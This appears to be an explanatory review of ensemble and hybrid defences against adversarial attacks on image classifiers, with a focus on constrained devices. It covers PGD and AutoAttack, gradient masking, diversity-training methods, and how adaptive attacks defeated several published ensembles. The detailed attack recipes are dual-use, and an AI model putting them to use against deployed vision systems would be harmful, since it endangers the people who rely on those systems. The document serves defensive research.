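# Ensemble and Hybrid Defences against Adversarial Attacks: Robustness Gains and Computational Cost on Constrained Devices

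## What are adversarial attacks, and what is a combined defence?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. The change is usually small, often too small for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Two research groups, one including Christian Szegedy and the other Battista Biggio, described such inputs in 2013. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of defences, but image classifiers are still vulnerable.

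A combined defence is either an ensemble or a hybrid. In an ensemble, several models decide together. A hybrid joins different kinds of protection, such as a filter that cleans the image and a classifier trained to resist attack. Every added part takes memory, time and energy, which are limited on devices such as battery-powered cameras and drones.

In a small teaching experiment reported in *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a compact network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 98.63% of unaltered test digits correctly. They then let an attacker change every pixel by up to a set limit, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Accuracy fell to 97.58% with a limit of 0.02, 32.47% with 0.15 and 0.41% with 0.30, so accuracy under attack can only be interpreted if the limit is known.

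### The attack as an optimisation problem

Take a classifier f and an image x that it assigns to the correct class y. The attacker wants a nearby image that f assigns to some other class. Searching for a change of class directly is awkward, so the attacker picks a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

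Here d is the number of pixel values and ε is the perturbation budget. The norm with the subscript ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The images within distance ε of x form a norm ball, which is a cube for this norm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so each colour value on the 0 to 255 scale may change by at most 8.

The perturbation budget is a convention, and it leaves out many attacks that matter for street cameras. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit et al., 2025) lists dozens of physical attacks that use stickers, printed patches, clothing or projected light. A patch can change a few pixels by any amount while leaving the others alone, so a limit on the change per pixel does not describe it.

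Within the convention, the standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. Despite its name it climbs the loss, one small step at a time:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then brings any pixel outside the budget back within it.

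A toy image of two pixels can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the model computes the score s = 5x₁ − 4x₂ − 0.4 and answers "cat" when s is positive. The image (0.60, 0.50) is a cat and scores 0.6. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, which here equals log(1 + e⁻ˢ), or 0.44. Its gradient at this point is (−1.77, +1.42), so the attack lowers the first pixel and raises the second to increase the loss. A step of 0.06 changes the image to (0.54, 0.56). The score drops to 0.06 and the loss rises to 0.66, but the model still answers "cat". A second step would lead to (0.48, 0.62). If the budget is 0.10 per pixel, this step exceeds it, and the projection returns the pixels to (0.50, 0.60). The score there is −0.3, so the model no longer answers "cat" and the attack has succeeded.

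The two steps lowered the score by 0.9, which is the budget multiplied by the sum of the weights' sizes (0.10 × 9). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values instead of two, and thousands of tiny changes that each lower the score add up in the same way.

Since the toy model is linear, a single step of size 0.10 would have reached the same corner. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Deep networks are nonlinear, so the gradient changes along the way and taking repeated steps makes the attack stronger. In the digit experiment, at a budget of 0.15, FGSM reduced accuracy to 60.20%, whereas 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 32.47%.

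### What the attacker knows, and what a test can prove

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients as above. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, but can still query it many times to estimate which input changes increase its error, or build an adversarial example on a substitute model and try it on the target. The second method often works because adversarial examples can transfer between models, a property called transferability.

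An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the particular defence. Many published defences look good only because they were not tested against such an attacker. For instance, Hummel and colleagues rounded each pixel to one of 16 levels before classification, and accuracy at a budget of 0.15 rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. But the attack images were generated before the rounding was added, and an attacker who knew about it would have targeted the model with rounding included. Hummel and colleagues rightly present the result as an illustration and do not claim strong protection.

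Rounding also leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. Gradient masking occurs when a model looks robust only because gradient-based attacks cannot find a useful direction. Multiplying the toy model's score by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but the gradient then contains the factor 1/(1 + e⁶⁰⁰), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD stays at its starting point, so the model appears robust in the test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, where nearly all entries of the gradient were zero until they scaled the scores down.

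Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. When a filter had no usable gradient, they ran it as normal but computed the gradient as if the filter did nothing. They also list signs of masking, such as black-box attacks doing better than white-box ones, random guessing finding adversarial examples that PGD misses, or an attack sometimes failing even with no limit on how much it can change the picture. Such an attack should always succeed, because it could replace the picture entirely.

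By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, using only known tools. Often the original tests used attacks that had broken earlier defences but were not adapted to the new ones.

The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right on unaltered inputs. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget.

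Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run one after another without tuning, to make the figures at least comparable. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, which defeats the multiplication trick. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the gap exceeded ten percentage points.

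Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test. The tool in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) assembles an attack for each defence from reusable parts, and on 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. This result is in tension with Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but both are reasons not to treat an AutoAttack score as final, especially for a defence with unusual parts.

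### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training: attack the model while it learns, and teach it the correct answer on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack described earlier. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to keep the average loss over the data (𝔼) small even after the attack. In practice, each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, so each update needed about eight passes through the network and back instead of one.

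Their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The same architecture with normal training had 95.2% clean accuracy, about eight points higher. Robust accuracy has improved since then, but the most robust models are still less accurate on clean images than the best undefended ones. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images.

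The extra passes in adversarial training happen in the data centre, so on a small device the finished model runs as fast as any other of its size. However, Mądry and colleagues found that robust classification needs a much larger network than ordinary classification does. When trained against PGD, their smallest networks predicted one class for every image, although they could learn the task well from unaltered images.

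### Ensembles, hybrids and two similar names

An ensemble defence consists of several models, called members, that receive the same input. The system may average their outputs or take a majority vote, and the two rules can give different results. Suppose three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.57, so the averaging ensemble outputs "cat", while a vote goes two to one against. Both rules require every member to run, so the computation grows roughly with the number of members.

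A hybrid defence combines different mechanisms. They can run in sequence, as when a purification step cleans the image before an adversarially trained classifier receives it, or in parallel, as when a detector checks the same input and rejects whatever looks manipulated. Chattopadhyay and colleagues group the available mechanisms by whether they act on the architecture, the training, the input before classification, or patches in particular. They add that each defence tends to suit particular attacks and none covers all of them. This is the usual argument for hybrids, but combined mechanisms do not necessarily cover each other's gaps.

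Some systems fit both descriptions. MixedNUTS, which Bunzel classes as a hybrid, combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one. Its clean accuracy is 4.27 points below that of the best undefended model, the smallest loss among the 98 CIFAR-10 models he compares at the 8/255 budget.

The term "ensemble" is also used for two methods that are not ensemble defences. AutoAttack is an ensemble of attacks used to test models. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that uses several models during training but produces only one. That model learns from adversarial examples made on itself and on a few other, fixed models. The method is meant to prevent a form of gradient masking, in which a network trained only against its own one-step attacks can learn to make those attacks weak instead of learning to resist them. One such network, trained on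 the large photograph collection ImageNet, had an error rate of 26.6% under the one-step attack, which rose to 64.8% when the attacker took a small random step first.

Training on adversarial examples from other models helped against black-box attackers. For another network, the worst error rate under transferred attacks was 27.0%, compared with 34.5% under standard adversarial training. Stronger white-box attacks still succeeded about as often as before. Ensemble adversarial training does not change the resources needed to run the model, which matters in practice for a device.

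### The devices, and why attackers can reach them

Constrained devices fall roughly into three classes. A microcontroller is a single chip that holds a processor and its memory. It typically has from tens of kilobytes to about a megabyte of working memory and draws from milliwatts to a few hundred milliwatts. An embedded computer with a small graphics processor, such as the board that steers a drone, has several gigabytes of memory and draws roughly five to a few tens of watts. A phone has comparable memory but shares it among all its running apps, and heat and battery life limit it to a few watts of sustained power. A network with ten million weights takes 40 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, which fits easily on the embedded computer or the phone. Even at 8 bits per weight, it takes 10 megabytes, which is too large for the microcontroller.

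Models on constrained devices face a different threat from models on servers because an attacker can possess the device. The attacker can buy a doorbell camera or find a downed drone, then query its model all day with no provider to log the requests or cut them off. At ten images a second, the 5,000 queries that Square Attack uses on one image take less than nine minutes, provided the device outputs its scores and not just its final answer.

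A device's owner can also open its case. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies of models that run on devices. The attacks it covers include reading out memory and extracting the model, which would give a black-box attacker white-box access. Hardware isolation makes this harder, but researchers have repeatedly found ways past it. About a third of the attack papers in the review concern adversarial attacks, but none of its defence papers address them. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because general defences such as adversarial training were outside the review's scope. Still, the review suggests that few people have built such defences specifically for devices.

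If every unit of a camera carries the same weights, an image file that fools one unit fools them all, though differences in lens and lighting can change the result of a physical attack. Adversarial examples made on one model tend to be less effective against other models. In the ImageNet experiments of Tramèr, Kurakin and their co-authors, one-step examples made on Inception v3 gave that network an error rate of 69.6%, but gave two other undefended networks error rates of only 38.0% and 39.2%. Examples can also be less effective against a network that has the same design but was trained from different starting weights. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD examples made on itself, and 64.2% against examples made on a separately trained copy.

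## Why might several models resist an attack that fools one?

Adversarial examples often fail to transfer from one model to another, and ensemble defences rely on this. If the members have different weaknesses, a change to the input that misleads one leaves the rest mostly unaffected, and their outputs can outweigh its mistake.

Ordinary ensemble members, however, have similar weaknesses. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to non-robust features, which are pixel patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to a person and change under slight noise. Networks trained separately on the same images tend to learn the same patterns, so one perturbation can mislead all of them. Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs of three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and attacked the ensemble with white-box PGD at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. Accuracy fell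 from 93.9% to 1.1%. An ensemble of eight networks reached only 2.8% under attack.

### How the angle between gradients limits an attack

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the average loss of an ensemble's M members. Let gᵢ be the gradient of member i's loss with respect to the image. The gradient of the average loss is the mean of these gradients, ḡ. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also treats ḡ as the gradient of the ensemble. A small change δ to the image raises the average loss by about ḡ·δ. If the attacker may move the image by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the best choice is a step of length ε along ḡ, which raises the average loss by about ε times the length of ḡ.

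Now assume that every gᵢ has length one and that every pair has the same cosine c, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Squaring the sum of the gradients gives M terms equal to 1 and M(M−1) terms equal to c, so

$$\|\bar g\|^2=\frac{M+M(M-1)c}{M^2}=\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M},\qquad \text{rise in loss}\approx \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}}$$

For three members with c = 0, the attacker achieves 0.58 of the rise possible against a single model. With c = 0.9 the fraction is 0.97, so the ensemble offers almost no protection. Adding more members with the same c helps little, because the fraction never falls below √c, which is about 0.95.

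Even in the favourable case, where c = 0, an ensemble gives limited protection against an attacker who knows all its members. A step of size ε along g₁ raises the first member's loss by ε and leaves the other two unchanged to first order, so an example made on one member does not transfer. But a step of the same size along ḡ raises the loss of all three members by 0.58ε. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation only √3 (about 1.73) times as large to raise every member's loss by ε.

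The calculation also makes two simplifying assumptions. One is that all members' gradients are the same length. If one member's gradient is much longer than the others, it dominates the mean, and Luo and colleagues point out that a white-box attacker can easily exploit that member. They therefore train the members to have gradients of balanced length as well as different directions.

The argument also assumes a Euclidean budget, but the usual budget limits the change to each pixel. The largest rise in loss is then ε times the sum of the absolute entries of ḡ. When the gradients cover all pixels with unrelated signs, this sum shrinks by roughly the same factor as before. But if one member uses only the left half of the picture and another only the right half, the attacker can change both halves by the full ε and raise each member's loss as much as if it stood alone, even though their gradients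 are at right angles.

### Why independent failures are too much to hope for

Suppose three models classify images by majority vote, and each fails on 30% of attacked images, independently of the others. Exactly two fail with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and all three fail with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the vote fails on 21.6% of images. If the models always fail on the same images, the vote fails on 30% and the two extra models give no benefit. If each model fails independently on 70% of images, voting raises the failure rate to 78.4%.

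Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019) describe the same two extremes in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*: averaging reduces uncorrelated errors in proportion to the number of members, but brings no improvement when the members are identical. They consider full independence unrealistic for networks trained on the same task.

Independence is a reasonable model of accidents, such as sensor noise, but an attacker searches for a failure. Suppose that for one particular image, 30% of the allowed perturbations fool each member, and that these sets overlap only by chance. A random perturbation then defeats the vote with probability 0.216, so 20 random tries give the attacker a 99% chance of finding one that works. PGD on the average loss is far more efficient than random sampling. A white-box attack can succeed if any perturbation within the budget fools enough members at once, however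 rare such perturbations are.

With ten classes, two misled members may give different wrong answers. Liu and colleagues note that the chance of different models giving the same wrong label is not high. But an attacker can choose one wrong class and push every member towards it. Liu and colleagues also describe attacks that build an example using several models at once, which makes it more likely to transfer to other models.

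### Training members to make different guesses

Ensemble members can differ in architecture, starting weights, pruning pattern or bit width. Varying the architecture alone seems to add little robustness. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tested several transfer attacks at a perturbation budget of 0.03. The most effective attack reduced accuracy to 8.6% for an ensemble of five models with the same architecture and 10.6% for an ensemble with mixed architectures. Researchers have therefore added terms to the training loss that penalise similarity between members.

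An obvious idea is to train the members to make different errors, but this would reduce their accuracy on ordinary images. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, leave the correct class alone and diversify the remaining probabilities. Their method is called adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. For each member, it removes the correct class from the output and scales the other entries to a vector of length one. The vectors from all members form the columns of a matrix V, and the determinant of VᵀV is the squared volume that they span. It is 1 when the vectors are all at right angles and 0 when two coincide. The full loss is

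$$L_{\text{ADP}}=\sum_{k=1}^{M}L_k-\alpha H(\bar f)-\beta\log\det(V^{\top}V)$$

Here Lₖ is the cross-entropy of member k, and H is the entropy of the averaged output, which grows as the probability spreads over more classes. Pang and colleagues prove that the volume term cannot work without the entropy term, because each member's best output would then put all the probability on the correct class and leave nothing to diversify. With both terms, the ideal solution for three members and ten classes divides the nine wrong classes among them. For a picture of a dog, one member might give 0.7 to "dog" and 0.1 each to "car", "frog" and "ship", while the others spread their remainder over different classes.

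Pang and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10 with three small 20-layer networks (ResNet-20). Under ten steps of white-box PGD, ADP raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01 and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. Error on clean images fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, and training took only about 10% longer.

However, the ADP loss only constrains outputs on the training images, so it does not limit how fast the probability of the correct class falls as the attacker moves away from them. When Yang and colleagues trained their own three-member ADP ensemble and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from five random starts, it kept 9.3% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Between 60% and 70% of adversarial examples still transferred from one member to another. At a budget of 0.02, their eight-member version kept 4.9% accuracy against white-box attacks but 0.4% against transferred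 ones, which suggests gradient masking. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later got around ADP with adaptive attacks.

### Training members to have different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi work on the gradients directly. They picture each model as having a set of directions that fool it, and try to shrink the overlap between these sets. As a cheap substitute for measuring the overlap, they use the cosines between the members' loss gradients:

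$$L=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}L_i+\lambda\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(g_a,g_b)\big)$$

The second term, gradient alignment loss (GAL), is a smooth approximation of the largest cosine between the gradients of any two members. The common ReLU activation outputs zero for every negative input, which fills the gradients with zeros and stalls training with GAL, so Kariyappa and Qureshi used a variant that has a small slope for negative inputs.

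The original tests of GAL cover only black-box transfer attacks from a substitute ensemble. For five ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.03, the most effective attack left the ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. GAL lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. At a budget of 0.09, the GAL ensemble had 11.7% accuracy under the strongest attack. When Yang and colleagues examined three members trained with GAL, more than 80% of adversarial examples still transferred between two of them.

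*TRS* (2021) offers a reason why one attack can fool two models even when their gradients are at right angles: a gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. For example, two zigzag decision boundaries can run side by side with their nearest segments at right angles. The gradients are then nearly always at right angles too, but an attacker who crosses one boundary soon crosses the other.

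A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. After a step δ, its loss can then rise by as much as g·δ + β‖δ‖²/2. If the step is at right angles to the gradient, the first term is zero but the second remains. When β is large, the angle measured at the original image therefore gives little protection. The theorem in *TRS* puts an upper bound on the probability that a targeted attack, one that aims for a particular wrong class, fools both models:

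$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\xi_1+\xi_2}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the two models' average losses on clean images. S is the largest cosine between their gradients on any input, B is the largest gradient length, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss either model assigns to the attacker's target class on a clean image. The bound applies only when the Euclidean budget is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

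As an invented example, let the numerator be 0.1, ℓ_min be 4 and εB be 1. If βε² is 0.2, the bound is 5.6% for identical gradients and 4.8% for orthogonal gradients. If βε² is 1.5, the bound for orthogonal gradients rises to 12.6%. Two smooth models with identical gradients can therefore have a better guarantee than two rough models with orthogonal gradients. A low cosine alone is not enough for a strong guarantee, although real transfer rates can be well below these bounds.

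The resulting training method, also called TRS, adds two penalties for each pair of members:

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(g_a,g_b)|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\big(\|g_a(\hat x)\|+\|g_b(\hat x)\|\big)$$

The absolute value prevents training from driving the gradients in opposite directions, which is the ideal for two models under GAL. Opposite gradients would make the members contradict each other and would cancel in the mean, a form of gradient masking. The second penalty uses PGD to find the point within a radius r of each image where the gradients are longest, and shortens them there. This tends to make the network smoother throughout the neighbourhood.

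On CIFAR-10, *TRS* reports 50.5% accuracy under 50 steps of white-box PGD at a budget of 0.01, and 15.1% at 0.02. With only the cosine penalty, accuracy at 0.01 fell to 0.0%. The same version kept 56.1% accuracy under one-step FGSM at 0.02, so a weak test would have made it look robust. Shortening the gradients only at the original images, without the search, gave 15.7% under PGD at 0.01.

According to *TRS*, the smoothness penalty contributes slightly more to the result than the cosine penalty. A smoother member is harder to attack on its own, so part of the improvement comes from stronger individual members rather than from differences between them.

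### Training members on each other's weaknesses

DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, targets non-robust features instead of gradients. Take a picture of a ship, xₛ, and a picture of a dog, x. The method changes the ship slightly until one layer of member j responds to it much as it responds to the dog:

$$x'_j=\arg\min_{z}\big\|f_j^{\,l}(z)-f_j^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

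Here fⱼˡ is the output of layer l. A person still sees a ship, but member j is likely to answer "dog". The method then trains every other member to classify the altered picture as a ship. With yₛ as the ship's label, member i minimises

$$\sum_{j\ne i}L\big(f_i(x'_j),\,y_s\big)$$

In DVERGE, the members take turns training, and the altered images change as the members learn. Ordinary adversarial training removes a model's weaknesses as far as possible, but DVERGE lets each member keep some non-robust features if they differ from those of the others. This preserves more clean accuracy than adversarial training, though DVERGE is only slightly faster to train. Training three ResNet-20 members took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, compared with 11.5 for adversarial training, 7.5 for GAL, 2.0 for ADP and 1.0 for an ordinary ensemble.

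Yang and colleagues report that only 3% to 6% of adversarial examples transferred between three DVERGE members. The following table gives their results for five members. In the transfer test, an image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 adversarial versions correctly. The white-box test used 50 steps of PGD with five random starts.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
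|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.2% | 0% | 11.2% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 91.1% | 33.3% | 32.2% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 55.0% | 47.7% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial training | 78.6% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 48.5% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 83.4% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 42.2% |

DVERGE works against transferred examples, but a white-box attacker still defeats it on nearly every image at a perturbation size of 0.03, close to the usual budget. Its accuracy on transferred examples also fell from 55.0% to 26.7% when the attacker trained the substitute ensembles with DVERGE too, which requires knowing the training method but not the weights.

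The white-box results allow a rough check of the square-root rule. If the members' gradients are at right angles, an ensemble of eight should withstand a budget √(8/3), or 1.63, times as large as an ensemble of three. Three DVERGE members kept 37.4% accuracy at 0.01, and interpolating between the published figures for eight members also gives 37.4% at 0.0163. The match is looser when the three-member budget is 0.02, at 10.2% against 8.6%. The agreement may be partly luck, since Yang and colleagues used different training settings for different ensemble sizes and the real angles may not be 90 degrees.

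If the rule is roughly right, it is a problem for small devices, because running eight members instead of three takes about 2.7 times as much arithmetic but lets the ensemble tolerate a budget only 63% larger. Keeping 37.4% accuracy at 8/255 would take about 30 members. It may also be hard to keep so many members different. In one of the five-member ensembles that Yang and colleagues trained with a larger budget, 79% of adversarial examples made on the second member fooled the fourth.

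For ensembles with adversarial training, the number of members made little difference. White-box accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.03 was 48.2% with three members and 48.9% with eight. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy and resistance to transfer, but reduced white-box accuracy at that budget. Yang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the networks' limited capacity, because a small member that learns diverse non-robust features has less room for robust ones.

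Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, focus more on making the members robust. Their method, iGAT, adds to existing ensemble defences. It creates adversarial examples against the whole ensemble, distributes the difficult ones among the members for training, and adds a penalty on the members' worst weaknesses. Because these examples attack all members together, the training no longer depends on the attacker choosing a single member.

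## Do ensembles withstand an attacker who knows the defence?

Published ensembles have usually lost much of their reported robustness, and sometimes all of it, once someone designed an attack for them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. An attacker with full knowledge of the defences defeated all three combinations tested.

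Instead of fixing a perturbation budget, He and colleagues looked for the smallest change that works. Their attack minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,J(F(x'),y)$$

Here x′ is the altered image, J is a penalty that falls as the classifier F moves towards a wrong answer, and c is the weight of that penalty. The distortion is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A defence helps to the extent that it raises the distortion an attacker needs.

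### Three combinations of weak defences

Feature squeezing runs one classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed with a median filter. It rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two should complement each other. The detector was 99.74% accurate on a balanced test set when attackers did not know about the defence.

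The attack of He and colleagues followed the gradients of the original and smoothed versions. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the search and kept only the images that passed the complete check. They succeeded on every image, with these average distortions:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
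| Both, with detection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination took 23.3% more distortion than fooling rounding alone. On CIFAR-10 it took less, which is odd because an image that passes the combined check should nearly always fool the rounded version too. The search against rounding alone probably missed some smaller perturbations. An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest distortion that would work, so any comparison between a combination and its parts depends on how thorough the search was against each.

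The specialists+1 ensemble of Abbasi and Gagné contains one network trained on all the classes and two specialists per class. One specialist is trained on the classes that the given class is most often mistaken for under attack, and the other on the rest. For ten digits this makes 21 networks. If they disagree, the system's confidence drops and it can reject the image. To defeat it, He and colleagues chose a wrong digit at random and added up the penalties of all the networks trained on that digit. These were the general network and half the specialists, so the attack had to make eleven networks choose the same wrong digit. It succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 2.50, 81.2% more than was needed to fool a single network.

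Under the square-root rule from the previous section, an attacker would need 3.3 times the distortion to fool eleven members whose gradients are at right angles. The measured factor is 1.8, which is probably too high because the single-network figure of 1.38 appears to come from attacks that accept any wrong digit, whereas the ensemble attack had to produce a particular one. For the 33 images whose target was a digit commonly confused with the true one, the average distortion was only 1.86.

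The parts of those two systems were meant to work together, but for the third test He and colleagues combined three unrelated detectors. Gong's is a separate network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, Metzen's uses the inner layers of the classifier, and Feinman's measures how unusual the values in the last hidden layer are. The system rejects an image if any detector flags it. The attack treats "adversarial" as an extra class, assigned whenever a detector flags the image, and searches for an image that falls in some other wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the required distortion rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 0.18 changes each colour value by less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale, which is too little to see.

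He and colleagues suspected that transferability made the attack easy, so they made adversarial examples against each detector separately and tried them on the others:

| Made against | Fool Gong | Fool Metzen | Fool Feinman |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector adds almost nothing to Gong's or Metzen's, because nearly every example that evades either of those also evades Feinman's. Gong's and Metzen's detectors overlap less, so an attacker who targeted only one would fail against the other about half the time. But the joint attack still needed a distortion of only 0.18. Transfer rates measure how often examples made to fool one detector also fool another, so a low rate doesn't show that the pair would withstand an attacker who optimises against both.

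### How the accuracy of ADP fell to zero

ADP, which trains members to spread their wrong guesses over different classes, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues noticed two oddities in the original results. At a budget of 0.02, ADP was more accurate than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% against 27.8%), and PGD, which starts from a random point within the budget, was less effective than an almost identical attack that starts from the original image.

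Both suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. The original test took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel can therefore move by the full budget at most, but the permitted range is twice as wide, from −ε to +ε. If the random start puts a pixel at the wrong end, ten steps cannot bring it to the other. Tramèr and colleagues used the published model and changed the attack one setting at a time:

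| Change to the attack | Accuracy left | Problem it corrected |
|---|---:|---|
| Original test | 48.4% | |
| Steps three times as large | 26% | Steps too short to cross the permitted range |
| 50 steps | 20% | Search stopped while still improving |
| 250 steps | 10% | The same; further steps changed nothing |
| Three attempts per image | 7% | Unlucky starting points |
| A second kind of attack | 5% | Images on which PGD gets stuck |
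| Second attack repeated | 0% | Unlucky starting points again |

The second attack, by Brendel and Bethge, works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the unaltered image. The original evaluation of ADP also used several attacks, but most were closely related to PGD and tended to fail on the same images.

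None of these changes exploits anything specific to ADP. The ensemble had little robustness, and running a standard attack for longer would have revealed most of this weakness before publication.

Verma and Swami's 2019 ensemble uses error-correcting codes. Each class has a binary codeword, each network predicts one bit, and the system outputs the class with the nearest codeword, so a few wrong bits should not change the output. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), but also nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. No classifier can then beat the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the attack had clearly failed.

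Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the code that combines the networks. It applies a squashing function and then several logarithms and exponentials, which is numerically unstable and ruins the gradient. Accuracy fell below 20% when they removed the squashing function and one logarithm and used a loss based on the gap between class scores. It fell below 5% when they also targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts each, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any step, not only the last. They also broke a third ensemble, EMPIR, whose members use different numerical precision.

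### One network as its own ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed an ensemble that needs only one network, which would suit a constrained device. Their system makes copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds noise and small random shifts, enlarges the copies again and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to the inner layers each make a prediction, and these predictions form the ensemble. The researchers had observed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the inner layers still mostly classify it as a dog.

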